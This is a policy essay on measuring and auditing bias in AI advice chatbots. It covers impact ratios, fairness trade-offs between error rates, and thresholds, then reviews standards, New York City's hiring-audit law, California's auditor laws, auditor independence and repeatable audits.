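American employment practice already has a well-known numerical limit, the four-fifths rule. It applies to the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 indicates adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*).

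The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is both statistically and practically significant. New York City's audit law for hiring software also uses impact ratios.

The ratio works fairly well for hiring because almost every applicant wants the job. With advice, it is often unclear which answer is favourable. Suppose a chatbot tells 62% of group A and 50% of group B to see a doctor. If that is the favourable answer, the ratio is 50 ÷ 62, or 0.81, and the chatbot passes. But a visit can also cost a day's pay and lead to needless tests. If not being told to go is the favourable answer, the rates are 38% and 50%, the ratio is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76, and the chatbot fails. The group that appears worse off also changes from B to A. The difference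 between the rates is 12 percentage points either way, so a limit on the difference would at least give the same result in both cases.

The ratio is also a poor guide when nearly everyone gets the right answer. Suppose a chatbot recognises 99% of emergencies in one group and 98% in another. The ratio is 0.99, which passes easily, even though the chatbot misses emergencies twice as often in the second group.

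The four-fifths rule was designed for shares of applicants and has no obvious meaning for an amount of money. It would be far too generous for salaries. Four-fifths of Daniel's $124,000 is $99,200, so the chatbot could suggest almost $25,000 less to Claire and still pass.

The most serious problem is that the ratio doesn't account for differences in need. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B need a doctor, a chatbot that correctly advised everyone on whether to see one would have an impact ratio of 0.50 and fail the four-fifths rule.

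### Why all the error rates cannot be equal

A standard could compare mistakes instead, but it would still have to choose which mistakes to equalise. Three rates describe how well a chatbot decides whom to send to a doctor:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of people who need a doctor whom the chatbot tells to see one.
- **Precision:** the share of people told to see a doctor who need one.
- **False-alarm rate:** the share of people who don't need a doctor whom the chatbot tells to see one.

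Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B need a doctor, and the chatbot has 80% sensitivity and 80% precision in both groups. The results for 1,000 people in each group are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need a doctor | 400 | 200 |
| Correctly told to see one | 320 | 160 |
| Wrongly told to see one | 80 | 40 |
| Do not need a doctor | 600 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 80 ÷ 600 = 13.3% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

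Healthy people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm, even though the chatbot is equally sensitive and equally precise in both groups.

A short derivation shows that this is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that needs a doctor, s the sensitivity and v the precision. Out of N people, the chatbot correctly sends s × p × N to a doctor. These people make up a share v of everyone it sends, so it wrongly sends s × p × N × (1 − v) ÷ v others. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who don't need a doctor gives:

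False-alarm rate = s × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

For group A this is 0.8 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8), or 13.3%. For group B it is 0.8 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8), or 5%. If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the chatbot never raises a false alarm.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a risk score is equally well calibrated in two groups, it generally cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who turn out to be at risk and the same average in both among those who don't. The exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with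 equal underlying rates.

Forcing the false-alarm rates to match could do considerable harm. To bring group A's rate down to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, the chatbot could correctly send only 120 of the 400 people who need a doctor, missing 280 instead of 80. For urgent symptoms, a standard should therefore compare sensitivity first, since a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary visit, and could require the deployer to publish the other two rates. The choice is less obvious for a benefits checker, because a false yes wastes a claimant's time and may lead to a debt.

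The conflict disappears in a counterfactual test, where the tester sends the same questions under different names. The same share of each group then needs a doctor, so a chatbot that ignores the names will have equal rates on all three measures. A standard could use this test to find unequal treatment without settling the conflict. But it would still need a comparison of error rates to find problems such as outdated rules on a disability benefit, which mainly affect the people who ask about that benefit.

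### A detectable gap and a gap that matters

Statistical significance does not determine whether a gap matters to anyone, and a standard that confuses the two will produce strange results.

Suppose a tester measures a salary gap of $400 in each of two tests of the same chatbot. That gap is close to the largest in the study by Kearney and colleagues. Suppose also that individual answers typically vary by about $5,000 around their average. With 100 answers for each group, the 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −$990 to $1,790, so the gap is not statistically significant. With 10,000 answers for each group, the interval runs from about $260 to $540, and the same gap is highly significant.

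The standard should compare the interval with the threshold. If it instead failed any chatbot with a statistically significant gap, a deployer could improve its chances of passing by running a smaller test. With a threshold of $1,000, the large test is a pass because the top of its interval is below $1,000. The small test is inconclusive because the true gap could be zero or could exceed $1,000, so the deployer should have to collect more answers before claiming a pass. Young and Matthews used similar reasoning when they checked whether differences in opioid advice were within 10 percentage points of zero.

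Statistics can't show that $1,000 is the right limit. Even a $400 gap would cost Claire about $4,600 over ten years if it carried over fully into her pay and she got 3% raises. Across a million women, the same gap would cost $400 million in the first year. A percentage limit might be fairer than a fixed sum, because $1,000 is 4% of a $25,000 salary but less than 1% of Claire's.

The evidence companies publish often lacks the information needed for such a rule. *AI is Statistics* (2026), from Britain's Royal Statistical Society, criticises evaluation metrics that are "inconsistent, opaque, or presented without information about sampling, uncertainty or variation across subgroups". The society warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead. It wants regulators to adopt a common statistical framework that requires companies to quantify uncertainty, analyse subgroups and test robustness. *AI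 Reg Needs Statistics* (Flynn, 2026) lists the recommendations of a later report, which include giving regulators the power to require evidence about high-risk systems.

The society's criticism is sound, but the society also claims that statistical tests can provide "objective thresholds" for qualities such as fairness. Tests can estimate how large a gap chance would produce, but people still have to decide how large a gap Claire should have to accept.

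### Whether a threshold can transfer between settings

Even the limit for what counts as chance can differ between populations. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this for decisions about people in different places, such as loans across a city.

Their measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications. A pair counts against the system if the person living in the area with the larger share of a protected group gets the bad outcome and the other person does not. Even a fair system scores above zero, because some such pairs occur by chance. The size of that baseline score depends on who lives where and on which outcomes already cluster in certain neighbourhoods, so a threshold that suits one city can be wrong for another.

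The researchers propose to standardise the procedure instead of the number. It has six steps:

1. **Declare who is comparable.** The regulator, with experts and affected people, lists the features that legitimately bear on the decision and justifies each one.
2. **Declare what a fair system could look like.** The regulator states how much outcomes may vary between places for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets.
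3. **Model the background.** The auditor estimates where the protected group lives and how people's recorded features vary with location, without using the outcomes.
4. **Calculate the disparity.** The auditor reports a range of plausible values, not a single score.
5. **Calibrate the result.** The auditor simulates fair outcomes for the same population many times and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
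6. **Report the verdict and its basis.** The report includes the declarations, the fair benchmark and the limits of the conclusion.

The declarations are value judgements, and the regulator must make them before anyone examines the outcomes, so that no one can adjust them to get a preferred verdict. The calculations in steps 3 to 5 follow from those judgements. In one set of simulations, loosening the declared limit on legitimate local variation reduced the share of unfair cities the audit detected from 46.6% to 14.6%.

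Two simulated cities show the danger of a borrowed threshold:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fair | Unfair |
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average for a fair system in that city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the city's own threshold | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Verdict with a borrowed threshold of 0.0441 | Flagged | Not flagged |

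Jafta and colleagues chose these cities to illustrate the point, but the results across hundreds of simulated cities also support it. When outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons, a borrowed threshold flagged 21.0% of fair cities even when the auditor knew the true background. Calibrating to each city reduced this to 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. In the more realistic case, where the auditor had to estimate the background, calibration reduced false findings from 9.2% to 3.4%, but it also reduced the share of unfair cities detected from 27.4% to 22.4%. The researchers acknowledge that an audit that detects only about one in five unfair cities gives weak evidence of fairness when it finds nothing.

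They did not test chatbots, but the argument applies directly to gaps between groups of real users, because users in different regions may have different jobs, illnesses and needs. It applies less to the average difference in a counterfactual test. If a chatbot ignores names, that average should be close to zero whichever questions the tester asks.

The standard could instead limit the share of answers that change when the name changes, but the tester would first have to repeat identical questions to find out how often each chatbot changes its answer anyway. A chatbot that answers at random would change many answers even if it ignored the name. A 5% limit could therefore fail that chatbot and pass one that answers identical questions consistently but is biased on 4% of questions.

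Despite this finding, a standard could still set a fixed limit. It could set $1,000 as the largest gap that users should have to tolerate, and require auditors to work out separately how much variation chance produces in the system they are testing. The limit would be a value judgment that a regulator could apply to many salary chatbots. Jafta and colleagues' method includes a similar tolerance, below which differences in scores or premiums count as immaterial. With a tolerance of $1,000, a $400 gap would count as zero and a $6,000 gap as $5,000.

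### What existing documents fix and leave open

The main technical documents on AI bias mostly govern process:

| Document | Status | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Published standard | A process for identifying and reducing bias, with a "bias profile" to record the decisions made | The acceptable gap for a particular product |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical specification, published in 2024 | Techniques for reducing bias in classification and regression | The acceptable gap, and how to treat open-ended advice |
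| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard, 2023 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system | The questions, groups, measure and threshold for a bias test |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework, 2023, with a supplement on generative AI from 2024 | Four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), including evaluating bias and documenting the results | How much risk an organisation may tolerate |
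| prEN 18283 | European draft, November 2026 | Concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias | Any threshold, judging by its published scope |

IEEE is an international engineering association, ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and NIST is the US government's standards institute. A company could follow all four published documents and still have no external limit on the difference between Claire's figure and Daniel's.

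TS 12791, which looks the most technical, only partly fits advice. Its techniques are for classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting a number), so they might help with a yes/no benefits checker or a single salary figure. They are less suited to a conversation in which a chatbot encourages one person to negotiate and warns another about the risk. *Standardised bias?* also points out that a technical specification does not have the status of a full standard.

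Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 could easily mislead customers, because it concerns the organisation and not the answers its chatbot gives. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that the standard requires organisations to assess AI risks but offers limited guidance on making a term like "fairness" measurable. The standard is also not meant to establish compliance with the EU AI Act, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

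The document with the most potential legal weight is prEN 18283. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing it at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act's rules on data. In June 2025 the working group's convenor presented an outline with the heading "Measures of bias (help welcomed)" (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). As of February 2026, the committee aimed to send the draft to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now lists an English draft dated November 2026.

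Several steps remain before companies could rely on the draft standard. National standards bodies comment and vote during the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows, but a temporary measure introduced by CEN and CENELEC (2025) lets AI drafts skip it after a positive enquiry, with any comments left for the next version. The Commission then reviews the standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only then would a provider that followed the standard gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities would presume the provider met the corresponding legal requirements. The process can be slow. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support at its enquiry, though it has since been published as a standard.

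The scope of prEN 18283 may also limit its use for advice. ETUC describes it as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. That could sensibly exclude a deliberate safeguard for children, but it also makes what counts as bias depend partly on the company's own specification. Because the draft supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, providers of most general-purpose chatbots would have no legal reason to follow it.

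Two newer international projects come closer to covering advice systems. ISO/IEC 26200 will cover the evaluation of language models, including test methods and ways to reduce bias, in fields such as health, finance and public services. ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* describes the other project, which was at an early stage in March 2026 and includes applications that patients use themselves. It concerns tools that healthcare organisations provide to patients, so it would cover a hospital's symptom checker but not ChatGPT answering the same question.

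## Who audits, and how independent the auditors are

A $1,000 limit on the gap between Claire's and Daniel's salary figures protects Claire only if the auditor can see enough of the product and is free to report a failure. These conditions often conflict, because the people with the best access to a chatbot usually work for the company that makes or sells it, while people with no ties to the company usually have to test it from outside.

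### Three kinds of audit

In an internal audit, a company's own staff test its product. OpenAI did this when it compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm to test it. In an outside audit, researchers or journalists test the product without the company's consent, as Kearney and colleagues did with two models that anyone can download.

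| Kind of audit | Usual access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Real conversations, system prompts, stored memory, unreleased versions and sometimes training data | Problems the staff have not thought of or would rather not find. The public may never learn of a bad result. |
| Commissioned | Whatever the contract allows, often data that the company selects | Problems in the data the company withholds. The auditor may also soften a verdict to keep the client. |
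| Outside | The public product or API, so only questions and answers | Hidden instructions, the effect of real users' stored memories, and error rates among real users |

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) cites research from other industries in which independent auditors tended to do better work than internal teams or contracted assessors. The different kinds of audit can also support one another. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured White faces over Black ones and women over men. Twitter later confirmed the bias, according to *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis written for legislators.

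### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI tools and is the main test of mandatory audits. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if they ensure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

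The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary on its website. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but does not have to examine age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool advances Black applicants at half the rate of White applicants can publish that result and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under federal law.

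Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city relied on applicants to complain and on the published audits to embarrass employers into using fairer tools.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". Groves and colleagues found evidence that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions.

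### What the published audits contained

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

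These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software is not covered, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ among employers of lower-paid workers.

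Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which the four-fifths rule indicates a possible problem. But employers had good reason to withhold bad results, since an applicant could use them in a lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

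Missing data made even the good results unreliable. Suppose a tool advances 50% of White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 150 Black applicants, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Of the ratios they could check, 70% might have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption in this example, and 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the rest.

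Some audits did not measure the tool. The city allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are similar on average for every group, however biased the tool is.

The rules also let employers pool their data with data from other companies using the same software, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it. One auditing firm gave tools a "pass" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

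### How auditors dealt with their clients

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They had invited 42 people, and some firms with published audits did not take part, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. The interviews still help explain why the audits were weak.

The people interviewed disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Many of them audited companies they already had a relationship with, and two said that advisory work paid better than helping companies with audits. Some employers had another department of the same company do their audits, reasoning that this counted as independent.

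Auditors also depended on clients and vendors for data. One auditor pointed out that the city gave so little guidance on selecting records that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid this.

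Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute part of the problem to the rules, which largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some firms filled these gaps conscientiously. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria that its authors developed for their own New York audits, including checks on the client's governance and risk assessment beyond the required ratios. But another firm could lawfully do much less and still call its work a bias audit.

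### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same number of companies and found 17 potential cases. Like the students, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary from the Comptroller's office reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent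 Bronx (2025).

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Better enforcement would not change what the law requires. Even if the department found every missing audit, the law would give it no power to stop an employer from using a biased tool.

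### What carries over to advice systems

A law requiring audits of advice systems would have the same weakness if deployers could decide whether it applied to them. A deployer could argue that its chatbot provides information, not advice, much as employers argued that their software only assisted a recruiter. A safer rule would depend on something outsiders can check, such as whether the product gives a salary figure when someone asks for one.

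Missing data would be less of a problem in audits of AI advice systems, because a counterfactual test with invented users does not require knowing the race or sex of real people. Anyone with an account can also repeat that test, whereas job applicants cannot see how an employer's software scored them. Only a comparison of error rates among real users would still require company records.

Publishing audits might also help chatbot users more than it helped job applicants. Someone who needs work may apply even if the employer's audit results are bad, but a person choosing between two free chatbots can easily pick the fairer one. The results would have to be easy to find, though. Students in the New York study often found nothing after clicking through 17 pages or more. Groves and colleagues and Gerchick and colleagues both recommend a central public collection of audits, which New York did not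 create.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. They regulate auditors more closely than New York does but do not require audits. Neither mentions bias or discrimination.

SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditor called an "independent verification organisation". The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply and what qualifies them. An applicant must show technical expertise, explain how it manages conflicts of interest, and list the metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers existing standards when it chooses auditors, but the law does not require it to write a bias test or set a threshold.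 Two approved auditors could therefore propose different limits on the salary gap, such as $1,000 and $5,000.

The law allows an approved auditor to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through this process is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

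AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The main rules on independence are:

- The auditor may have no financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
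- The auditor may not assess a system or process that it materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody may work on an audit of a part of the business for which they had material responsibility as an employee in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit.

Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this ban, so an auditor could apply for a job there within days of finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

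The auditor must describe any important evidence or access it lacked, which would expose some of the weaknesses found in New York. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it, so Claire might never learn that her chatbot had failed.

Both laws also define a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A counterfactual test of salary advice examines the chatbot's answers, so it might not count unless it was part of an assessment of those controls. As with a process standard, a company could pass such an audit even if its chatbot suggested lower salaries to women than to men.

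In July 2026 Illinois adopted a law requiring major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. According to the Assembly committee, the bill concerns catastrophic risks and gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. Similar access would be valuable in a bias audit, but the Illinois law does not provide it.

### How SB 813 lost its legal immunity

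Under an early version of SB 813, from March 2025, California's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI systems. A company with a certified system would have had a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of these organisations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

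The committee's analysis warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would compete for customers, most easily by requiring less of them. Immunity would have made this worse, because a lenient certifier would give a company the same protection as a strict one, and injured people would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how far the bill moved:

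| Version | Who approves auditors | Who writes the standards | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Each private certifier | Defence against most injury and damage claims |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general, under new rules on conflicts of interest | Each private certifier, subject to minimum requirements | A presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
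| Mid-2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using criteria from a new state commission | The commission, in two tiers | An audit would be relevant but not conclusive, under amendments proposed in July |
| Final law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No single body; auditors propose their own methods | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Removing the immunity made the law safer for the public, but the law also lost the commission, which would have written common standards for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the commission's seven members could not have enough expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The objection is reasonable for a small commission working alone, but specialist working groups could have addressed it. The final law keeps working groups and requires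 them to include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but it does not reserve places for people who use AI advice.

### Whether auditing needs standards first

At a July 2025 hearing on AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors, the Chamber called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's work. It warned that registering auditors without such standards would encourage audits of doubtful quality and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business could not function without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Both arguments appear in Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third-party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing.

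Supporters could have made a better argument from the history of financial auditing. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, and from 1933 federal law required independent audits for companies selling shares to the public. The American accounting profession began issuing formal Statements on Auditing Procedure only in 1939, after auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins had accepted nearly $20 million of assets that did not exist. Licensing and even compulsory audits came before detailed standards, and failures helped show what the standards should contain.

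The comparison with financial auditing is weaker in other respects. Financial auditors in 1933 already had a common unit, money, and long-established bookkeeping conventions. Bias auditors may disagree about which questions to ask, which groups to compare and whether a difference is a fault. Investors receive the audited accounts, while users have no right to see a Californian AI audit. If audits are voluntary, a company that expects to fail one can avoid commissioning it.

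The Chamber's warning about distrust also has some merit. From 2029, auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, which customers could mistake for state approval. The agency has to publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but few people who see the advertisement will look for it. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there are few for bias in advice.

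These problems justify adding standards, but they are a poor reason to delay the register. The register can list auditors, ban obvious conflicts of interest and collect complaints before anyone agrees on a salary threshold, but it cannot yet show that the auditors' verdicts are right.

### Who pays the auditor

Banning fees that depend on the result is necessary but does not make an auditor independent. Suppose an auditor charges a deployer a fixed $100,000 a year. If the auditor fails the chatbot and the deployer hires another firm for the next four years, the auditor loses $400,000 in fees, even though no payment depended on the result.

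Financial auditing has had the same problem despite its standards. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from judging their own work, but it provides for investigating complaints, not for routine inspections.

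*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a stronger remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

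The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much the central fund contributed on its own. Rechecking worked because pollution has a true value that can be measured. It would work fairly well for a counterfactual test of salary advice, which a second team can repeat, but less well for a judgement about whether a long answer is condescending.

Some AI companies accept the case for separate funding. In a June 2026 policy framework quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. The proposal concerned severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the argument applies equally to bias. A levy on deployers could fund audits, and a public body could choose the auditors. Companies would still pay, but they could no longer reward lenient auditors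 by rehiring them.

### When the deployer cannot inspect the model

Even well-paid, independent auditors may not get the access they need, because the company that commissions the audit often does not control the model. New York's law binds employers, but most of them rent their software from vendors. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors withheld data to protect proprietary systems and that non-disclosure agreements blocked access. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. The city put the duty on employers partly because it had little power over software companies based elsewhere. California is better placed to regulate AI developers directly, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

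Suppose a small careers charity builds a salary chatbot on a large developer's model, and an auditor finds that it suggests salaries $6,000 lower to women than to men. The charity can show the auditor its system prompt, memory settings and retrieved documents, but it cannot show how the developer trained the model.

If the charity's access allows it, the auditor can still learn something about the cause by sending the same questions to the model without the charity's additions. If the gap is then $5,000, most of it probably comes from the model. If it falls to zero, something the charity added probably caused the gap. The comparison does not identify the cause within the model, and the auditor would have to repeat it whenever the developer released a new version.

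Knowing the source of a bias does not fix it. The charity could tell the model to ignore gender or give everyone the same pay range, and test whether that worked. It could not retrain the model, and it may have too little bargaining power to make the developer do so.

The developer could commission one audit and share it with every deployer, which would be much cheaper than hundreds of separate audits. In New York, the 18 employers with published audits had only 13 different reports, because some posted the same report as their vendor. But a developer's audit cannot cover a system prompt that a deployer writes later. Raman and colleagues propose a division of work between developer and deployer that would also suit audits, if developers gave deployers their test results too. Groves and colleagues similarly recommend that future laws place duties on vendors as well as on the companies that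 use their software.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside audits avoid the problem of who pays, but they expose researchers to legal risks. A large counterfactual test may need automated questions and false identities, either of which a company's terms of use may forbid. Groves and colleagues also warn that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, is unclear about some methods of collecting data.

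American courts have reduced the risk that researchers will be prosecuted for audits. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by creating fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, even if this broke the sites' terms of use. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also helps researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for biased salary advice may not count as security research.

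Researchers have much less protection against the companies whose systems they study. A company can close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections on AI systems to study bias and similar problems. It declined to recommend it, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms and control of their platforms rather than from copyright law.

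California's new laws do not fill this gap. AB 1405 protects employees of auditing firms who report their employer's misconduct, but not outsiders who test a chatbot. Researchers who only examine a chatbot's answers probably would not have to register under the law, but it gives them no right of access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data to study risks such as discrimination, but only from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large.

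A legislature could protect outside audits by barring companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts for good-faith bias tests. The law would need conditions, because companies have a legitimate interest in stopping people from overloading their services or collecting other users' conversations. A test with invented users and a reasonable number of questions would do neither. Without such a law, researchers can reduce their risk by testing downloadable models on their own computers, but the results may not apply to the closed products that many people use for advice.

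## How a bias audit can be made repeatable

An independent auditor with full access to a chatbot can still publish a result that nobody else can reproduce. Suppose one auditor reports that a salary chatbot suggests $6,000 less to women than to men, and another reports no difference. The deployer will probably quote the second report, and Claire can't tell which is right. The auditors may have tested different versions of the product, signalled gender in different ways or asked too few questions.

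### Three kinds of repetition

An audit can be repeatable in three senses:

| Who repeats the audit | What stays the same | What a matching result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| The same team | The system, the questions and the method | That the result came from chance variation in the answers |
| Another team with the same protocol | The system and the written instructions | That the result came from the original team's slips or unwritten choices |
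| Another team with a different valid protocol | The system and the purpose of the audit | That the result came from one particular way of asking |

If a team always sends the same 100 questions under the names Claire and Daniel, it might get nearly the same gap between the two sets of answers every time, and so might any team that copied its instructions. The gap could still come from something about those names other than gender.

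A regulator who fines a deployer needs audit instructions that another team can follow to reach the same verdict, because the deployer will want to check it. Claire also needs the result to hold across different protocols, because she will word her question in her own way, and a gap that appears under only one protocol may not affect her. Different protocols will rarely produce the same dollar figure, but they should agree on whether the chatbot exceeds the limit. If they don't, the auditors should be able to explain why.

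### A test whose format changed the result

Researchers have reported opposite biases in the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favored women when choosing from a set of job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when evaluating candidates one at a time. Lukk suspected that the test format was responsible and built a test that varied it.

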